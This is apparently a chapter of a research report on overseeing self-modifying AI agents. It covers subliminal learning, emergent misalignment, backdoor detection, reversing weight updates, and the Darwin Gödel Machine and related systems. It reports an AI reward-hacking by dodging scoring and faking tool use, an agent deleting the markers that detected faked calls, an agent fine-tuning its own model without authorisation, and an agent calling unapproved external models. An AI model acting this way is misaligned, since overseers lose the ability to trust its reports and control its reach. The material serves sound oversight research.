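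All five count as self-modification because in each case the model's own output leads to a lasting change in its weights. The discarded copies in the first three don't count by themselves. SELFWRITE is the clearest case of an agent changing how it makes later changes, since each edited model makes the next edit. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, every session started from the original weights, so each new edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it.

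### Models that keep training after release

Few deployed agents learn by changing their own weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents whose developers set the weights at release and rarely update them, because each update requires training equipment, risks forgetting and calls for new safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the new tests as the main drawback, because a released model's benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights.

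*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on conversations with users. The company collects billions of tokens of conversations with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, more than 30 newer versions would come out during a week-long safety review.

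In a test with real users, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in people's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. To carry out a task, Composer has to issue commands in a set format, and the company originally left conversations with invalid commands out of the training data. Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The company corrected the reward in both cases.

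Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder when real users are the judges, because people who want their work done will complain. That is plausible for broken commands, but a clarifying question looks reasonable to the user who gets it. The company discovered Composer's habit of asking such questions by monitoring how often it edited code across many conversations. A refund agent trained in the same way might learn to ask for another photo whenever a claim looked difficult, and no single customer would see the pattern.

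Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, its model for suggesting code, and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that trains deployed agents on their own experience and stores past attempts so that it can train on them more than once. On one adversarial task, agents forgot less when the service updated their weights than when they kept the experience in their context. So weight updates don't always cause more forgetting than the alternatives, though a result from one task doesn't show which generally causes more.

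Composer's retraining counts as self-modification in the broad sense, because the model's own conversations shape its next weights. It is a less central example than SELFWRITE, because the company defines the reward and decides when to train and what to release. It would not count under Lin and colleagues' definition, which requires the agent to make those decisions.

### Agents that train other models

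Some agents now train language models as a task. Zhang and Li cite two 2026 projects of this kind, PostTrainBench and FT-Dojo. This training changes the agent itself only if the model it trains will later run the agent. If the refund agent fine-tunes a separate model to sort the shop's email, it is changing a tool.

In an experiment by the security research company Irregular, a coding agent fine-tuned the model it ran on, although nobody had told it to train anything. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes a setup in which one openly available model ran both the agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language and initially got every test query wrong. Irregular asked the agent to fix the incorrect answers. The agent had access to the application's code,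 the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version. It traced the wrong answers to the model underneath the application, trained that model further and put the new version into service. Later instances of the agent would therefore run on the new weights too.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application's code. They proposed updates more reliably than they completed them. According to Irregular, training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering steps, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody authorised. Before letting an agent train any model, an overseer therefore has to find out what else runs on that model, including the agent itself.

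## Inspecting and undoing weight changes

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its refund agent every night on that day's conversations, and one morning the agent approves claims it would have questioned a week earlier. An overseer can investigate by reading the conversations, comparing the model before and after training, or testing what the agent now does. Reading the conversations reveals less than one would expect.

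### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from training data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. A teacher model received a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the prompt, but it named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers trained to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency through numbers.

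The numbers did not have this effect when Cloud and colleagues put them in a model's context instead of training on them. The preference therefore takes effect only when training changes the weights, and isn't a coded message that the model can read.

A short calculation shows how unrelated data can do this. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference between the two outputs changes the student's weights by

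s = η Jᵀ J Δ

Here η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and Δ is

Δ · s = η |JΔ|²

This is never negative, so a small step that makes the student answer more like the teacher, even on a question about numbers, doesn't move its weights away from the teacher's and usually moves them closer. The calculation assumes that the two models started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues' own account, as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), makes the same assumption.

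In the owl experiment, the teacher and student differed in their prompts, not their weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how the effect can still occur. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights so that they add a similar list even without the prompt.

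Checking the content of the data does not stop this. Gisler and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love dolphins, then had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. An AI judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words associated with dolphins. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt. The gain was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. However, the preference transferred strongly for only two of the five animals tested.

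Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

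Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights, though in a very small, 160-million-parameter model. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, and the median rise among those runs was 35 points. When the two models started from different weights and saw their original training data in a different order, only 19% of runs beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

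Subliminal learning is therefore fragile in general, but conditions favour it most when the teacher and student are the same model, as they are when an agent trains on its own outputs. Many such agents also use adapters. A reviewer who approves all of the refund agent's conversations can't rule out new habits in the next version.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Sometimes the training data plainly shows what a model will learn, but the behavior spreads surprisingly far. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on coding conversations in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

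Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't cause misaligned answers, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. They suggested that such a request explains the code without implying that the assistant is malicious. But when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the second control with GPT-4.1, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class.

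The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper on controlling models' internal activity, reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. If the refund agent trained on conversations in which it had misled customers about their rights, it might also become less honest about delivery dates or product safety.

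An overseer can partly predict where such effects will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the original model on the training data and on hundreds of test prompts, and measured how close its internal activity on each prompt was to its activity on the training data. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best-performing layer in each combination. Format also mattered. Rewriting the same lessons from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

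Examples in a model's context can have a similar effect without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of dangerous advice about money or extreme sports and then asked unrelated questions. Misaligned answers were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as sample answers by the assistant than when it appeared in documents to consult. With documents, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1%, but it rose to 68% when the prompt asked the model to continue the documents' style. Several other models showed no difference between the two formats.

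Bad examples are easier to deal with in the context than in training data. The overseer can find them in the log, and a new session without them starts from the original model. Once a model has been trained on them, deleting the data doesn't undo the changes to its weights.

### Comparing a model before and after training

An overseer who has kept the old model can look for the change inside the new one. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, known as its activations. If both versions read the same text, the difference between them is

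δ = h(after) − h(before)

where h is the list of activations at a given layer and token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how to turn δ into words. The researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the training and averaged δ at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average into the words most closely associated with it. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which exaggerated whatever the training had introduced. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, yielded words such as "culinary" and started writing about cakes when asked for a joke.

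The researchers tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences, and the comparison yielded the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", which nobody could have found by reading the numbers. An AI investigator with access to the results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise examines the adapter itself to identify subliminally learned traits, without access to the training data.

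Each of the 33 models had learned one narrow thing, which makes the change unusually easy to see. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. A night of the refund agent's conversations would cover kettles, towels, couriers and angry customers, so a bad habit learned from a few of them might leave a much fainter trace than a dataset about cakes.

Another approach, *Watch the Weights* (2025), subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the directions in which the difference acts most strongly, and monitors conversations for activity along those directions. In nine tests on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is in the text, it flagged 93% to 100% of responses to the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It was less reliable on three models trained to forget certain material, where it flagged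 between 36% and 95% of questions about that material.

Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. If the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a day, a 1% rate means 100 false alarms daily. A harmful habit that appears in five cases would be easy to overlook among them.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) tested ways of comparing weights, activations and outputs on models with backdoors. The best method translated the weight difference into words, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten words. Training can hide a backdoor from the other methods by penalising the model whenever it gives the backdoor's words any probability on ordinary text, but this didn't affect the comparison of weights.

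Comparing weights failed to reveal the backdoor in two cases. In one, the model's internal units had been reordered, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the old and new weights hard to match. In the other, only certain layers had been trained. Methods based on activations and outputs still worked in both cases, so an overseer should use more than one kind of comparison. This is especially important because a developer might train only some layers to save money, with no intention of hiding anything.

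### What tests of behaviour miss

Testing the new model is the most direct way to check a weight change, because harmful behaviour matters more than how the weights changed. But tests can only reveal behaviour that their questions prompt.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator could find hidden behaviours in other models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded if any guess was right.

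| Investigator's tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Adding a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that prompts it to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes plain text for it to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools generated many varied prompts instead of examining the model's internal activity. Tools that read or altered that activity helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but hardly at all with models that had learned it from example conversations. The best prompting tool also lost most of its advantage on models trained on conversations when they were trained more strongly not to confess. This is a problem for overseers of self-training agents,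 which usually learn from conversations.

The success rates may underestimate what an overseer can now do, because much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are available and none of the tools compared a model with its earlier version. But allowing ten guesses is generous, since in practice someone would have to investigate every wrong one. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

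Some behaviours also appear only in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and the other dishes were safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. It also behaved normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

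Insecure code had a stronger effect. After training on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code. The refund agent's harmful lessons would also make up a small part of its training data, so an overseer should write test questions that resemble the conversations containing those lessons. Li and colleagues' finding that harm is greater on questions similar to the training data supports this.

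A test can also check for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's preference can appear in the student as a related preference, sometimes more strongly than the original. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of teachers that preferred wolves often named the wolverine as their favourite animal.

A trait may still be present in a model's weights even when it never appears in the model's answers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls. The students often mentioned owls with their usual system prompt, but never without it. Their activations still shifted in the direction associated with owls on every test prompt. Adding a student's activation shift to the untrained model made that model mention owls even without the system prompt.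 A clean test result therefore shows only that the behaviour did not appear under the conditions tested.

### Whether weight changes are reversible

Loading a checkpoint saved before a weight change restores exactly the earlier weights. With the same scaffold and context, the model then behaves as it did before, apart from its normal variation between runs. Lin and colleagues list irreversibility as one of four properties that distinguish weight changes from changes to text, and write that weight changes "cannot be precisely rolled back". Taken literally, this is wrong for any system that keeps a checkpoint.

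Detaching an adapter is just as exact, since the original weights never changed. But if the developer has merged the adapter into the model and thrown away the original weights, subtracting it may not restore them exactly. Computers store weights with limited precision, and rounding can lose information. Suppose a computer kept only three digits. Adding 0.06 to a weight of 9.96 gives 10.02, which the computer stores as 10.0. Subtracting 0.06 then gives 9.94, not 9.96. Real weights have more digits, so the errors are smaller.

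Lin and colleagues have a stronger case when nobody kept a copy. A basic training step changes the weights according to

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀)

where ∇L(θ₀) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, calculated at the old weights θ₀. To reverse the step exactly, the overseer would need that direction, but only the new weights θ₁ remain. Calculating it at θ₁ gives a slightly different answer, and the errors add up over thousands of steps. Wang and Qi draw the line in the same place, between changes with a saved copy and changes without one.

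A lost prompt is just as hard to recover as lost weights, so the difference between weights and text is smaller than Lin and colleagues suggest, and it is partly a matter of storage. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and a year of nightly copies would take up about 51 terabytes. If the shop trained only an adapter with 1.6% as many weights, a year of copies would take up less than one terabyte. A company that can retrain such a model every night can afford either.

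Wang and Qi's platform can restore the previous adapter at once, but they still require a person to approve weight updates because they don't trust the automatic test that approves them. This is sensible, because even a company with good backups may take weeks to notice a bad update.

### Removing one lesson

By the time overseers find a bad weight update, the agent will probably have learned other things worth keeping. Loading a checkpoint from before the update discards them all, and subtracting only the bad update doesn't work either, because later updates built on it.

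Subtracting the weight change from one lesson may not undo that lesson if the model has learned another since. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Lesson A moves the weight halfway to 10, which takes it to 5. Lesson B then moves it halfway to 4, which takes it to 4.5. Subtracting A's change of 5 leaves the weight at −0.5, whereas learning only B would have left it at 2. The results differ because B's change depended on where A had left the weight.

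The reliable way to remove an unwanted weight update is to load the checkpoint saved before it and repeat the training that came after. This takes more computing, and the operator must have kept the later training data. If the agent learns from its own conversations, that data may include conversations it had after picking up a bad habit from the unwanted update. Retraining a clean model on them could bring the habit back.

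Vo and colleagues showed that a habit can pass to a fresh copy of a model through training data that looks unrelated to it. They built chains of models in which each generation was a fresh copy of the same original, trained only on numbers written by the previous generation. The first teacher mentioned owls in all its answers to the test prompts. Its student did so in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did. The researchers had chosen two of the three chains because most of their teachers' outputs passed the filter, so the trait would probably fade faster in a typical chain. An overseer who wants to remove a habit by retraining should leave out everything the agent wrote while it had the habit, including conversations that look harmless.

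Retraining can be too expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called unlearning, that train a model to stop showing certain knowledge or behaviour. These methods often suppress the knowledge or behaviour without removing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which a few steps of further training brought back the unwanted behaviour. Suppression may be enough for an agent that never trains again, but an agent that trains every night could regain the behaviour in its next session.

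Overseers can also test for suppressed behaviour by briefly training a copy of the model on examples of the behaviour they suspect. If the copy learns it unusually fast, the model probably had the behaviour already.

Corrective training, in which developers train a model on good examples after bad ones, can remove most misalignment but not all of it. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Afterwards, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the system prompt asked for Python code, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave none. The remainder is small, but an overseer using standard questions would not test for it.

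A quick correction may also be an illusion. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. Just 40 good examples seemed to correct it, and it resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice corrupted the model again. If the refund agent's corrective examples are all long and apologetic, the agent may mostly learn to write long apologies.

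Developers can also correct the model's activations each time it runs, without changing the weights. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning had shifted a student's activations mainly in one direction. Resetting the activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the acquired trait. In the experiment with risky financial advice, steering the model towards honesty lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Both methods are easy to switch off, but a good deal of the learned behaviour remains.

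A correction that works for one model may harm another. Li and colleagues identified the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that direction from the activations of a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's answers became more misaligned. An overseer therefore can't rely on one standard correction for every bad update, and has to test each correction on the model that needs it.

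### One user's adapter or everyone's model

Suppose the shop's agent serves many sellers. It could learn from all of them by updating one shared model, but removing a single lesson from that model later would be difficult. It could instead leave the shared weights unchanged and train a separate adapter for each seller. If one seller's adapter then learns to skip photos, only that seller's customers are affected, and the overseer can remove the adapter's file without changing what the agent has learned from other sellers.

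An update to the shared model affects every seller at once. It also mixes their lessons together, so removing one seller's lessons at their request poses the same problem as lesson A. Rare behaviour also matters more. Suppose the shared agent has a million conversations a month, and 1% of them contain a cue that makes 0.41% of its answers misaligned, the rate that remained after corrective training in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. The agent would give about 41 misaligned answers a month, but a seller with a hundred conversations would probably never see one.

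However, while separate adapters keep one seller's training from affecting other sellers, training on one subject can still change a model's behavior on others. Emergent misalignment can occur with adapters, so if a seller trains one on misleading sales talk, the model may also give that seller bad safety advice. Testing would also take more work. The company can examine one shared update thoroughly, but with 10,000 sellers it would have 10,000 adapters to check, each of which could go wrong in its own way. Each seller's data would at least be narrower than the combined data, which should make the changes easier to see when comparing activations.

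The company also has to keep the adapters' outputs separate. If it later trains the shared model on conversations from all its sellers, the training data will include text written with the faulty adapter. Subliminal learning is more likely because the adapter was built on the shared model, and detaching the adapter afterwards won't remove anything the shared model has learned from it.

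## Changes to the agent's own code

An edit to the scaffold is easier to inspect than a weight update, which slightly changes billions of numbers, because a programmer can read the new code, test it and compare it with the old version. But the scaffold contains many of the controls on the other layers. A refund agent that can edit the scaffold can remove the photo check and change the log that would have shown the overseer what happened.

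### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The agent makes each rewrite and then tests it on a benchmark, whereas the Gödel Machine that Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 would have needed a proof before each rewrite.

It starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model, a short prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files and overwrites them. Each round then has six steps:

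1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive of earlier versions.
2. **Read its failures.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It also sees the test results and the tests themselves, which the agent couldn't see while working.
3. **Propose a feature.** o1 picks one general improvement and describes it as a request to a programmer.
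4. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own program, which produces a new agent.
5. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
6. **Store.** A new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

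The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent gets a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of selection is proportional to w. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solved half its tasks and has no children, so its weight is 0.5. The second also solved half but has four children, which reduces its weight to 0.1. The third solved only 20% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.05. The system would pick the first about 77% of the time, the second 15% and the third 7%. Even weak agents can therefore become parents.

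The agent could change its prompts, tools and workflow, but the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and gave the agent no control over the archive, the formula for choosing parents, the diagnosis by o1 or the benchmark. So the agent could decide how to carry out an improvement, but not which versions would survive or what would count as success.

### What it achieved in 2025

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which mostly consists of tasks the search had not used, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

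Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because every later version had to build on the latest edit, however bad it was. When the starting agent made all the edits, scores rose but then levelled off. This suggests that agents better at coding also made better changes to themselves. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000.

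These results date from 2025 and come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now far behind the best models. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds to do well on current coding benchmarks. The experiment is still useful for oversight because it shows in detail what happens when an agent edits its own program many times.

### Reading the code and watching its use

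One of the most productive edits in the SWE-bench run changed the tool for editing files. The old tool could only overwrite a whole file. The new one replaces a specified piece of text and makes no change if that text is missing or appears more than once. The agent also wrote tests for these cases. A programmer could review all this in a few minutes and would also notice that the agent had removed the command for overwriting existing files.

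The reviewer still wouldn't know what the agent would do with the new tool, because the model chooses which tool to use at each step. It might use the new one to make smaller, safer edits, get stuck when the text it wants to replace appears twice, or ignore the tool and overwrite the file from the command line. The tests show that the tool works when something calls it correctly, but someone has to watch the agent on real tasks to learn when the model calls it.

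The effect of the same code also depends on the model. When the researchers ran the best scaffold from SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the share of tasks solved rose from 19.0% with the starting scaffold to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.0% to 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues describe both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of about one point on Polyglot are weak support for that. If a shop switches its refund agent to a new model, it should repeat its tests of the scaffold even if the code has not changed.

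Even the model that writes an edit often fails to predict its effect. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still do basic code editing, although each edit was meant to improve the agent. These failures are easy to detect because the agent fails its first ten tasks, but an edit that made an agent slightly careless would be much harder to notice.

Edits also accumulate. The best agents could view part of a file, make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account and have another model choose the best solution. Each feature is simple, but an overseer who wants to know why the agent submitted a particular solution has to follow all of them together. The archive helps by recording each agent's parent and what code changed. But a reviewer can't skip the unsuccessful versions, because some of their code may survive in the final one. The best agent on SWE-bench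 descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents.

Human review was still manageable at this scale. Since o1 had seen the hidden tests, it could have suggested features that contained the answers. The researchers read logs and code changes and found no sign of this. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and if a careful review takes half an hour, one person can check 80 edits in a working week. At that rate, a company with a thousand agents that each rewrote their own code once a day would need 500 hours of review daily.

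### A perfect score without a solution

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learned to satisfy the scoring program without fixing the problem it was supposed to fix. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to invent tool use, writing that it had run the tests and that all of them had passed when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to correct this, scoring each new agent on how well it avoided inventing tool use.

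To detect faked tool calls, the scaffold put special markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. A model that faked a call tended to imitate the record, including the markers, so the scoring program counted a fake whenever the markers appeared in the model's own text. An agent earned the full 2 points only if it used real tools throughout and never faked a call.

Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67 by checking whether a tool had really run and deleting the invented text if it hadn't. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers. The scoring program then found no fakes because the model had no markers to imitate, but the model could still invent tool results.

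The researchers had told the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the code that looked for them. Agents cheated more often when that code was visible, so hiding it helped, but the agent could still edit the evidence its score depended on. A reviewer who read the edit might not have been suspicious either, because a comment in the new code described it as a move to a more structured format, which sounds like routine tidying.

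Suppose the refund agent's score depends on the number of complaints, and its own scaffold counts them. If an edit stopped the counting, the shop would see a month with no complaints. The shop could prevent this by counting complaints in a separate system that the agent can't modify, but the agent could still lower the count in other ways, such as making the complaint form harder to reach.

### What a sandbox limits

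All this took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files. An agent in a sandbox can delete its own program or fill its disk without harming the computer that hosts it. Zhang and colleagues also set a time limit on each run so an agent stuck in a loop couldn't use up resources indefinitely. They limited network access, monitored the agents' scores and code, and never used the resulting agents in real software development. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

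Sandboxes and time limits restrict what an agent can reach and how long it can run, but they don't ensure that its score is valid. The agent that removed the markers got a perfect score while staying within both limits. Someone who trusted that score could have released the agent with the fault still in it.

The researchers list the narrow task as another safeguard, because the agent edits only its own Python program and the benchmark rewards only coding. Most surviving edits will therefore probably concern coding, but an agent that can run any command can still attempt anything the sandbox allows. Zhang and colleagues warn that edits made purely for a benchmark score could accidentally introduce security weaknesses.

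A deployed agent has to act outside its sandbox to be useful. The shop could test each new version of its refund agent with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. But the version that passes must write to real customers and pay them, and from then on the systems it connects to have to enforce its limits. For example, the payment company could refuse any refund over $50.

### When the agent can edit its limits

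The Darwin Gödel Machine left most of the process for improving agents in the researchers' hands. Other systems give the agent more of it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, gave a language model access to its own program while the program was running. The agent can read the code in memory, test how well it works, replace parts of it and then continue with the new version. Their update rule is

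πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

Here π is the agent's method for solving tasks, I is the procedure that makes changes, r is the latest score and g is the goal. I appears on both sides because the procedure also produces its own replacement.

Yin and colleagues tested this in 100 trials on maths problems written in several languages. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of the trials, and in 14% the agent ended up worse than it had started. Another 4% of the trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself and so couldn't repair the damage. Most trials ended with a better agent, but if the refund agent rewrote itself while handling requests, customers would have to deal with it during the temporary drops in performance.

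In the same experiments, the agent scored higher when it controlled its own permissions. It solved 64.2% of the maths problems in the main comparison, where it had to use GPT-3.5, and 90.6% without such restrictions. Most of the improvement came from using stronger models such as GPT-4o, rather than from a better program for GPT-3.5. The agent had started sending requests to these models on some tasks, although nobody had told it to.

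A refund agent that did this would send customers' messages to another company and run up a bill there. An overseer who looked only at the score would see an improvement. To stop it, the shop would have to block connections to unapproved services with a control outside the agent's code, since the agent could edit a list of approved services kept inside the scaffold. Yin and colleagues likewise recommend running such agents in a sandbox and setting clear rules for what they may change.

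*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making its improvement procedure editable too. It puts two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. Instead of a detailed diagnosis from o1, the first meta agent gets a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can also look at earlier results.

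The system improved on several kinds of task. On one, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the agent's median score over five runs rose from zero to 71.0% after 100 rounds. Part of the gain was trivial, because the starting agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers let only the original meta agent make edits, the median stayed at zero. A reviewing program designed by people scored 63.0%.

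Changes to the improvement procedure also carried over to new subjects, which matters more for oversight. The researchers took programs that had evolved on paper reviews and on designing rewards for a walking robot, and gave them 50 rounds to learn to grade solutions to olympiad maths problems. Accuracy rose by 63 percentage points with both the evolved meta agent and the evolved task agent, by 62 with the evolved meta agent alone, and by 10 with the evolved task agent alone. There was no gain with neither. An overseer who approves an edit to the improvement procedure because it worked well on refunds is therefore also approving its effect on later changes to how the agent handles deliveries or warranties.

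In these runs, the meta agents built themselves a memory and a score-tracking program without being told to. In one note, a meta agent recorded that a new version was accepting 94% of papers, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous edit, and planned a fix. Such notes could save an overseer hours of work, but the agent can edit its own memory and logging code, so they are only as reliable as the agent itself. The researchers also logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs and code changes, and published the logs.

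In the main experiments, the agents couldn't change the scoring program, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or the choice of parents (the archived agents that produce new ones). The researchers fixed these partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. In a smaller experiment, the newest agent controlled the choice of parents, which began as a random draw. In all five runs, agents soon replaced the random draw with rules that balanced high scores against trying neglected candidates.

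The agents' rules gave an average test score of 49.1%, compared with 42.8% for random choice and 53.2% for the researchers' own formula, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The arrangement also creates a new risk, because a fault in the newest agent can influence which other agents have descendants, even if those agents' code doesn't contain the fault.

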